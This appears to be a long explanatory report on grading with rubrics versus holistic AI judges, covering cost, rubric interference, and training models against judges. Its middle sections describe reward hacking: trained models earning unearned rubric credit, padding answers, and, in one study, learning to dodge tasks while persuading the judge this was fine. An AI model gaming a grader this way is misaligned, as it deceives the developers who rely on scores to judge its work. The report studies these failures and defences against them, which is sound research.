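Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, sets what is allowed before anyone drives, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them. Rules therefore tend to be cheaper overall when they are applied often. If a rule costs $10,000 more to write than a standard but saves $50 in every case, the savings cover the extra cost after 200 cases.

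Grading fits only half of this pattern. A rubric takes more work to create than an instruction to pick the better answer, but it often takes more work to apply as well. The lawyers in JudgmentBench took more than twice as long to score an answer with a rubric as to compare two answers without one.

Kaplow distinguishes between whether a law's content is fixed in advance and how detailed it is. A speed limit is fixed in advance and quick to apply because it is simple. A rubric with 20 criteria is both fixed in advance and detailed, so a grader has to work through every criterion each time. Holistic grading may also be cheap partly because graders aren't required to work as hard as a court, which has to decide what a vague standard means and defend its decision.

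### Sixty calls or three

Suppose three AI judges grade an answer against 20 criteria. If each judge receives one criterion per request, grading takes 3 × 20 = 60 calls, while one overall verdict from each judge takes three. One pass of Gunjal and colleagues' training has 320,000 answers, so a single judge would need 6.4 million calls to grade them on 20 separate criteria, compared with 320,000 calls for overall verdicts.

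The number of calls exaggerates the delay, because software can send many requests at once. It also exaggerates the cost. Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models make the same 5,003 decisions twice, first with one criterion per request and then with the whole rubric in each request:

| Judge | 5,003 requests, one criterion each | 1,021 requests, whole rubric each | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
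| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 19% |

The number of requests fell by four fifths, but the cost fell by less than half. Most of the cost was for text the judges produced, and they had to reason about and explain each criterion either way. Luna's and DeepSeek's providers also charged less for instructions repeated from one request to the next, which reduced the cost of separate requests. DeepSeek's saving may have been smaller because more expensive providers handled its second run.

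A judge that gave only one overall verdict would probably cost less still, since it would need only one explanation. But holistic grading can also take several calls per essay. In the random-pairs trial that Benton and Gallacher examined, each essay appeared in about 13 comparisons. Each comparison covers two essays, so an AI judge would need six or seven calls per essay to do the same.

### Marking all the criteria at once

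Putting the whole rubric in one request cuts the 60 calls back to three and still produces all 60 decisions, but a judge's verdict on one criterion can then depend on which others are in the request. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and tests for it by comparing a criterion marked alone with the same criterion in a full list, lengthening a short list, changing the order, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations.

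On HealthBench's medical conversations, the open model Qwen3-32B gave 88.7% of criteria the same verdict whether it judged them alone or in a list. Because each answer has many criteria, every verdict stayed the same for only 36% of answers. If ten verdicts each have an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will stay the same about 30% of the time. Random variation between runs was too small to explain the changes, since the models' repeated evaluations agreed at least 98% of the time.

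Longer lists made the problem worse. On scientific questions from the ResearchQA dataset, which the judges scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores changed by an average of 0.20 points when it judged two criteria together and 0.36 points when it judged eight.

As in Epstein's war games, such changes can cancel out in the total. Qwen3-14B once graded a short answer about business ethics on three criteria. It gave 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability when it marked the criteria separately, and 4, 2 and 4 when it marked them together, for a total of 10 both times.

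The researchers reduced interference by training each judge to match its own separate verdicts. The judge first marks a full list, and software cuts its written analysis into one piece per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge then reads each piece with only that criterion in view. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's, without any human labels. The table shows the share of answers for which every verdict was the same alone and in a list:

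| Judge | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after | ResearchQA, before | ResearchQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 34% | 22% | 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 38% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 25% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 18% | 12% | 34% |

More consistent verdicts were not always more accurate. When Qwen3-8B marked full HealthBench lists, training lowered its agreement with GPT-4.1, a stronger judge, from 77.3% to 73.1%. The other three judges gained between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it saw the full list than one criterion at a time, so the other criteria may have given it useful context. Training also made the judges' analyses longer, which offsets some of the saving from fewer calls.

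Studies disagree about how much accuracy judges lose by marking the whole rubric at once. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found that judges were more accurate when they marked one criterion at a time, and Peng and colleagues found the same on long coding records. Rao and Callison-Burch found little difference overall. Across 27 combinations of judge and dataset, switching to the whole rubric significantly raised accuracy in two and significantly lowered it in two. The length of the work may explain the disagreement, since no text in seven of their nine datasets was longer than 1,114 words, while Peng and colleagues' coding records were many times longer.

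Individual verdicts changed even where accuracy did not. The judges graded a tenth of the work again, and on that sample switching methods changed more verdicts than re-running the same method did, by 3.5 percentage points for Gemini, 9.5 for Luna and 10.3 for DeepSeek. Marking everything at once is therefore safer for an average score than for feedback on particular criteria.

A compromise is to judge every criterion first and then return only to the disputed ones. RubricEval did this with four judges to save work in building its benchmark. In a pilot test, the judges' verdicts matched human labels 96.6% of the time when all four agreed, but the majority vote matched only 69.5% of the time when they were split.

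### Judges that write nothing

Since most of the cost comes from writing, a judge that writes nothing can be much cheaper. A decision model receives a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without any text. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two of these, Jev from the company TypeSafe and Perplexity's Decider, with the same three language models. These are the totals for the 5,003 decisions, with the language models marking one criterion per request:

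| Judge | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | 29 seconds |
| Decider | $0.06 | About 2.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | 14 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | 16 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | 105 minutes |

The decision models were about as accurate as the language models. Each decision model was compared with the language models 27 times, three times on each of nine datasets. Jev was significantly better in four comparisons and significantly worse in four, while the Decider was significantly better in eight and significantly worse in five. The other comparisons showed no significant difference, though many were too imprecise to rule out a real one.

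An evaluator can match a language model and still be inaccurate. On essays by people learning English, Jev matched the human label for the essay's level only 13.4% of the time, and the language models did so between 14.1% and 29.8% of the time. The Decider reached 47.1%, close to the 51.4% agreement between human raters.

The two kinds of judge also made many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and compared them with the three language models' verdicts on the same items. In 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), the models gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%. For the Decider's errors, the match was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected under independence. Some of these errors may be doubtful labels, because the human raters often disagreed about the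 same work.

An evaluator could let Jev make the decisions it is confident about and send the rest to a language model. In simulations, this matched the most accurate language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine datasets. But it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.0 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off with hindsight. The gain is limited because the judges share mistakes, and a slower judge can correct a faster one only where the slower one is right and the faster one is wrong.

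Long rules need not slow a machine down either. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, describe a judge from their own company that converts the description of each score level into a set of numbers once and stores it. The judge then matches each new answer to the stored description that fits best. With five levels, this took about 28 milliseconds whether each description was 10 tokens or 3,000. An ordinary Qwen3-8B judge, which reread the descriptions every time, slowed from 32 to 516 milliseconds over the same range. RubriX needed 423 milliseconds the first time it processed the longest rubric, so most of the time spent on a long rule came at the start, much as in Kaplow's analysis. At 28 milliseconds each, 20 criteria would take a little over half a second, even one after another.

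Meckel also complained that the extra calculation did little for realism, and this half of his complaint is harder to dismiss. Paramasivam and Rajkumar found that the rankings RubriX, Jev and the Qwen judge gave JudgmentBench's legal answers were almost unrelated to the lawyers' marks, with average correlations of 0.068 or less. These judges also give no reasons, which Verdy's umpires were obliged to give their players. A training reward may need only a number, but a developer who wants to know why an answer failed would have to use a slower judge.

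### When speed still favours discretion

Applying a rubric can now cost less than asking a language model for one overall verdict. At the average prices in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, 20 decisions by Jev would cost about $0.00025. A single decision would cost about $0.00037 from Luna and $0.0041 from Gemini, and an overall verdict from either would probably cost at least as much. So cost is no reason to give up the rubric where a decision model is accurate enough.

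Writing the rubric can still be expensive. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at about $200 an hour. At that rate, a rubric that took a lawyer two hours to write would add $25 to the cost of each answer if it graded 16 answers, but only 4 cents if it graded 10,000. Question-specific rubrics worked best on medical answers, but the cost of writing each one can only be spread over answers to a single question. Models can write these rubrics more cheaply, and in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment the model-written ones worked about as well as the physicians', but somebody had to supply reference answers first.

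Discretion is therefore still faster when a person grades a few pieces of work, or when an umpire must decide on an unexpected move before anyone could write a rule for it. It may also be faster for long records of AI agents at work. Marking 20 criteria separately on a 50,000-token record means processing a million tokens, and marking several at once made judges less accurate on such records. Decision models might avoid processing so many tokens, but Rao and Callison-Burch tested them on much shorter work. For a benchmark or training run that applies the same rubric to thousands of short answers, speed is no longer a good reason to prefer a holistic judge.

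## Can AI systems learn to exploit a rubric, and is holistic judgment any safer?

AI systems can learn to exploit a rubric, and holistic judgment has not proved safer. Models trained on rubric scores learn to earn points that stronger judges would not award. They also learn to earn points fairly while their answers get worse in ways the rubric does not cover. A more accurate judge greatly reduces the first problem but does not solve the second. Holistic judges also have exploitable preferences, and in one 2026 experiment a small model learned to beat much stronger models by exploiting those preferences.

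### How a score becomes a target

Most of the experiments below use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, often 16, and the training judge scores each one with the rubric, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

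Because of the division, a tiny scoring error can affect training as much as a large improvement would when the answers in a group are otherwise equal. Suppose four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, and the last one is ahead only because the judge wrongly credited a minor criterion. Its advantage is 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. If the last answer had scored 0.90 because it was much better, the four advantages would have been the same.

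A model can learn to exploit a rubric without seeing it, by finding gaps through trial and error, whereas a Prussian officer had to study the tables before he could exploit them.

### Measuring exploitation

A rising score during training may mean the model is improving or exploiting the judge. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues had a separate panel of judges mark the same answers with the same rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The panel was made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its marks were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed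 on 92.1% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the first, two reject the second, and none rejects the third. Only the first counts as exploited, because a single vote in favour is enough to clear a criterion, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%.

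| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, all three panel members rejected nearly two thirds of the model's new credit. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, also stopped improving. It rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Models two and four times as large had similar results with the weak judge in medicine. Exploitation again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

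The remaining exploitation under the strong judge is less certain. When medical and science experts marked a separate set of answers, the panel members' macro F1 against the experts' marks ranged from 0.794 to 0.813. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.802 and 0.801, so it was about as accurate as the models checking it, and some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's mistakes. The result for GPT-4o-mini is more certain. It agreed less with the experts, at 0.763 and 0.745, and a fixed error in the panel would not explain why exploitation kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once.

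Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so the researchers looked for a warning sign that needs no panel. They had the model write ten answers to each question with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. A smaller difference means the model has learned to follow the rubric more closely without being shown it. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last check in every run, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop training earlier.

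### Where the false credit comes from

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel refused it. They fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented:

| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Names the drug and its maximum daily dose | Names the drug but gives no dose |
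| Assuming something the answer leaves out | 34.6% | Explains why the patient must not stop the steroid suddenly | Warns against stopping suddenly but gives no reason |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | Identifies the rash as an allergic reaction to the antibiotic | Discusses the side effects of antibiotics in general |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the share of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The model being trained apparently learned to trigger the judge's existing errors more often instead of finding new kinds. However, language models diagnosed and sorted the cases, which may have made the pattern look tidier than it was.

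*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether AI judges give credit only when the required content is present. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything the criterion asked for and leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference was only 11.1 percentage points, so training with such a judge would give a model little reward for supplying the required content.

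Some weaknesses are easier for a model to find than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a rubric judge by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, plausibly because training rewarded the two together. Six runs are few, but the result suggests that rubric writers should worry most about features that often accompany good work without making it good. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines published weaknesses of real judges and identifies which ones a model exploits when it trains against a given judge, so that developers can screen judges in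 advance.

### Accurate marks on an incomplete rubric

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly will reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves out what is bad about it. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's on 500 questions. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they judged with each question's rubric, but they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

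The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubric mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria of that kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about correctness or avoiding faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not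 every way an answer might be false, padded or irrelevant.

Using a stronger judge reduced this problem but did not remove it. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model on a more balanced rubric, which would have been the best test of their explanation.

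### Do the judges without a rubric deserve the last word?

The trained model got worse only if the judges without a rubric were right, and there are reasons to doubt them. Their instructions were far from neutral. The prompt described what low and high scores meant for each of the five qualities in the table, then asked for an overall score. Two of the five, concision and relevance, explicitly penalised padding, so an answer nearly three times as long was likely to score lower on both.

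The judges were also told to count false claims, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter one with none. A longer answer can contain more errors even if each statement is just as reliable, and that may have happened here. In the researchers' analysis, answers that met more of the criteria rewarding inclusion tended to make more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). Suppose one answer gets one of its ten claims wrong and another gets two of 20 wrong. Judges following the prompt would favour the first, but some patients might prefer the second because it tells them more.

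No physician compared the two models' answers. The closest substitute is the score on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote. The trained model improved from 0.214 to 0.316 on it, but HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on including things.

Other evidence supports the judges that had no rubric. All three panel members, from different companies, preferred the untrained model on at least 68% of questions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found a large loss after training on weighted medical rubrics, measured by physicians' criteria rather than a holistic judge's preferences.

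The loss was smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons that produced a winner, and the overall rating fell by 0.24. A likely contributor is length, since the answers grew to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8. This is a likelier reason than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, to which Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder result. Those rubrics cannot explain the verdicts, because the judges never saw them and the model had not trained on them. The trained model probably did get worse, but by how much depends on how strongly a reader objects to length.

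### The preferences of holistic judges

A judge that gives only an overall verdict can be swayed by features that no rubric would mention. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured this with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. Some pairs had the same content with and without formatting such as headings and bullet points. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for its rival, so 0 means no bias and 1 means that the judge always chose it:

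| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Some preference for formatting might be reasonable, since it can make text easier to read, but every judge except GPT-4o chose the formatted answer at least 73% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people who judged 30 of the pairs. The judges could tell useful length from padding when the difference was obvious. All five preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one in at least 88% of cases. The samples were small, and all five models are now old.

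The order of the two answers, once a well-known problem, had little effect, with a bias of at most 0.04 for any judge. This may not hold for other kinds of judge. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge images as well as text and found that some still changed their verdicts when the answers were swapped. Length influenced them even more.

AI judges also favour their own answers. Pombal and colleagues compared how often a judge overrated its own answers with how often it overrated those of unrelated models. The bias was clearly worst in pairwise comparison, perhaps because the judge sees its own answer next to another model's. Marking criteria separately produced about as much bias as giving one answer a single score, so the format mattered more than the rubric.

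Self-preference persisted even when a program could verify each criterion. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met if they had written the answer themselves. On HealthBench, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, enough to change the ranking of leading models. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias on the verifiable criteria but did not eliminate it. The bias was also stronger on criteria that describe faults than on those that describe merits. Adding penalties, the obvious remedy for a lopsided rubric, may therefore work less well when the judge comes from the same family as the model in training, because the judge may overlook the faults that the penalties describe.

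### Training against an overall score

Over-optimisation means pursuing a high score so hard that the quality the score stands for starts to fall. Researchers knew of it before rubrics became common in training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits Leo Gao and colleagues with measuring it in 2023 for learned reward models, which are trained to predict preferences and give each answer one overall score. As training continued, quality rose and then declined.

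Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its overall scores, from 0 to 9. Some of these judges scored answers immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge to train other models and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

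Judges that did not reason produced the familiar pattern in training, in which the scores they gave rose while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. The two kinds of judge had very different effects in training. This was hard to foresee from an ordinary accuracy test, because both had agreed with GPT-OSS-120B to a fairly similar degree on a fixed set of answers.

Models that trained with a reasoning judge scored highly with GPT-OSS-120B too. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was appropriate. The same tactic worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares whole answers. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, both much stronger models. The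 scoring instructions had already included a rule against manipulative answers.

Liu and colleagues also gave rubrics to the non-reasoning judges, but training with those judges still did not produce good models. Training with pairwise comparisons instead of scores led to similar manipulation.

Holistic judges may also miss damage from rubric training. In the experiment with planted flaws, a model that learned to exploit a bonus for a particular tone scored 43.2 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, they scored 10.7 and 10.6, respectively. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the planted preferences. The flaw may instead have done less harm on Arena-Hard's more general questions.

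Exploitation is easier to trace and repair with a rubric-bound judge than with a holistic one. A rubric-bound judge gives credit for each criterion separately, so an auditor can find the criteria where the credit wasn't earned. Measuring the exploitation rate depends on finding them. An overall score of 8 out of 10 doesn't show the auditor which criteria received credit.

### Changing the rubric during training

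A fixed rubric gives a model a fixed target to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to separate questions. The scores it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's scores fell about 22 points from their peak, and late in training every answer reached the length limit.

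Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. All answers to the same question face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and at least three criteria always remain. A trick that satisfies one criterion then pays only when that criterion happens to be present, while a good answer should do well on almost any selection. The method needs no extra judging. The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600, using the better of two dropout rates, 30% and 50%:

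| Model | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, dropout | Science, full rubric | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the 8B model's medical score by 0.5 points, probably because too little of the rubric was left to describe a good answer. A rival method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most lowered the score by 1.2 points, possibly because those were the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

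The medical gains may be mostly luck. The researchers repeated one dropout run, using the 4B medical model and a 50% dropout rate. The first run scored 26.2%, which produced the three-point gain in the table, but the second scored 23.1%, no better than training on the full rubric. The science gains for the two larger models are bigger and harder to dismiss, though each comes from a single run.

Dropout also slows the decline more than it raises the peak. In science, the 8B model peaked at 67.5% with the full rubric and lost 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria removed, it peaked at 69.8% and lost 16.4 points. Stopping near the peak would help a developer far more than using dropout and continuing to train. Stopping at the right time requires a reliable warning sign, such as an occasional check by a stronger judge.

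Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout. If two criteria cover much the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the shared requirement 50% of the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across six comparisons. The largest gain, for the 4B medical model, was measured against the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. Averaging both runs of each method cuts that gain to about 0.9 points.

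Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes both the marking and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for meeting the requirement, containing the required content and being supported by evidence, and the criterion earns the lowest of the three. An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 earns 0.1, so a favourable impression cannot make up for missing content. Between stages of training, the software gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails and rewrites unclear criteria. It accepts a rewrite only if agreement with a reference panel improves and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed.

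PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, gives a test that no judge's taste can affect:

| Model | Ordinary rubric training | Best rival training method | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric beat ordinary training by 6.0 to 20.4 points. But the rival methods change only the training algorithm, and the best of them came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric, so most of the gain does not require a new way of grading. Each figure comes from a single run, so the remaining lead could be chance.

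The finished rubric was of little use on its own. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh Qwen3-4B on it without revising it further, the model scored 9.0% on the hard questions in HealthBench, compared with 13.0% for MetaRubric and 10.6% for ordinary training on the original rubric. The revisions seem to have helped because they responded to what the model was getting wrong at the time, so a developer cannot simply publish the improved rubric for others to reuse.

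### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before a model exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in rounds. One language model writes a poor answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the poor answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia, so the system would add a check for that error. The system stops after seven rounds, or sooner if several in a row produce no change.

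The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, the best rival method reached 74.0%, and RubricArmor reached 77.1%. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. On JudgeBench, the improved rubrics averaged 4.7 criteria, up only slightly from 4.4, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

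Models trained on RubricArmor's rubrics also got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained on other rubrics. GPT-4.1 graded all of these tests, so they share the weakness that Liu and colleagues exposed. The researchers also did not measure exploitation during training. RubricArmor kept its lead in the scores that corrected for length and formatting, which rules out the simplest kind of exploitation. The system also depends on a language model to recognise serious defects, and the model's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

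Training on rubrics improved the results here, even though these tests include whole-answer comparisons like those that Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model lost. On Arena-Hard, for example, Qwen2.5-7B's style-corrected win rate rose from 53.5% to 56.6%. The length of the rubrics may be one reason for the difference. The medical rubrics in the dropout experiments, from the same collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used, averaged about 30 criteria, so a model could keep gaining points by adding material. With four or five criteria, a model soon runs out of additions that earn points.

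## Can a judge be bound by rules and still use discretion?

Yes, and the best-tested way is to use discretion in writing the rubric. AI judges chose the better answer more often when a model first compared the two answers and wrote criteria about how they differed. Less evidence supports letting a judge depart from a rubric while applying it. Most AI judges almost never answer "cannot tell" when they have that option, and the researchers who recommend passing doubtful cases to a person have mostly not tested that approach.

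The options differ in who holds the discretion and what record it leaves:

| Use of discretion | Who holds it | What a reader can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | The rubric's writer, human or AI | The criteria, but not why the writer chose them |
| Revising criteria | Whoever proposes and approves the edit | The old and new wording, with test results for each |
| Overriding a rule | The judge | The rule's result, the judge's result and the stated reason |
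| Answering "cannot tell" | The judge | Which criteria have no verdict |
| Using several judges | Each judge, then a voting formula | Every vote and reason |
| Referring the case | A person | The AI verdict and the person's correction |

Suppose a maths question asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. The rubric gives 2 points for finding that the last number is 199, 5 for using the formula for an arithmetic series and 3 for reaching 10,000. One answer uses a method the rubric's author did not foresee: because (*n* + 1)² − *n*² = 2*n* + 1, adding the odd numbers in order produces each square in turn, so the total is 100², or 10,000. The proof is correct, but a judge who treats the rubric as a fixed checklist gives it only the 3 points for the total.

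### Writing criteria from preferences

The simplest approach is to use judgment once, before grading starts. Lin had a powerful model turn each exam into a rubric, which cheap judges then applied. But this works only if the rubric's writer foresees the good answers, and nobody foresaw the squares proof. A model can avoid this problem by writing the criteria after it reads the answers.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, trained a model to do this, using pairs of answers whose winner was already known:

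1. A large model analyses each answer on the qualities that matter for the question, and backs each point with quotations from the question and the answer.
2. It compares the two analyses and writes a short rubric that explains why one answer won.
3. A judge applies the rubric to the same pair. The researchers discard the rubric if the judge picks the wrong winner.
4. A smaller model learns from about 3,000 examples to write rubrics for new pairs.

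The table shows how often a Qwen3-8B judge picked the preferred answer on three benchmarks:

| Guidance | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Rubric written in one step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Rubric written after contrasting the answers | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

The one-step rubrics helped on RewardBench but made little difference on the other two benchmarks. The gain over a preference judge also depends on which preference judge is used for comparison. BR-RM, a judge of the same size trained to reason about answers, averaged 85.2%, almost as much as the untrained judge with the contrast-based rubrics.

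Writing rules after seeing the answers is risky because whoever writes them can choose the winner. In one case, a user asked for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer was a complete paragraph, and the other was a long, heavily formatted report that stopped mid-sentence. A judge without a rubric preferred the report. The rubric model then wrote one rule against cut-off text and another against unrequested headings and bullet points, and the report broke both. The rules are sensible, but they reflect a judgment already made more than they constrain it.

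### Adapting criteria under a fixed guideline

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits this freedom with a general guideline that stays fixed during grading. The guideline covers how to write criteria, which ones to put first and which failures are unacceptable in any answer. For each pair of answers, the judge lists the differences, writes weighted criteria about them and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. A formula outside the judge then combines the scores into a weighted average.

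Suppose the system compares the squares proof with an answer that uses the series formula but mistakenly reaches 9,900. The judge might write three criteria: a correct total (weight 5), valid steps (weight 3) and a clear layout (weight 2). If the squares proof scores 2, 1 and −1, the result is (5 × 2 + 3 × 1 − 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 1.1, so it wins. The judge chose the criteria and weights, but every choice is on record. The method only determines which answer is better, though, so a student would still need a mark.

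The researchers developed the guideline by having a model propose additions, deletions and changes, then keeping the versions that best matched people's choices on about 2,000 pairs. For particular subjects, human experts reviewed the system's mistakes and approved further edits, which raised accuracy on a set of Chinese-language preferences from 80.9% to 82.3%.

Removing parts of the system shows which ones mattered. These scores are for a large Qwen3 judge:

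| Version | RewardBench v2 | Chinese preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
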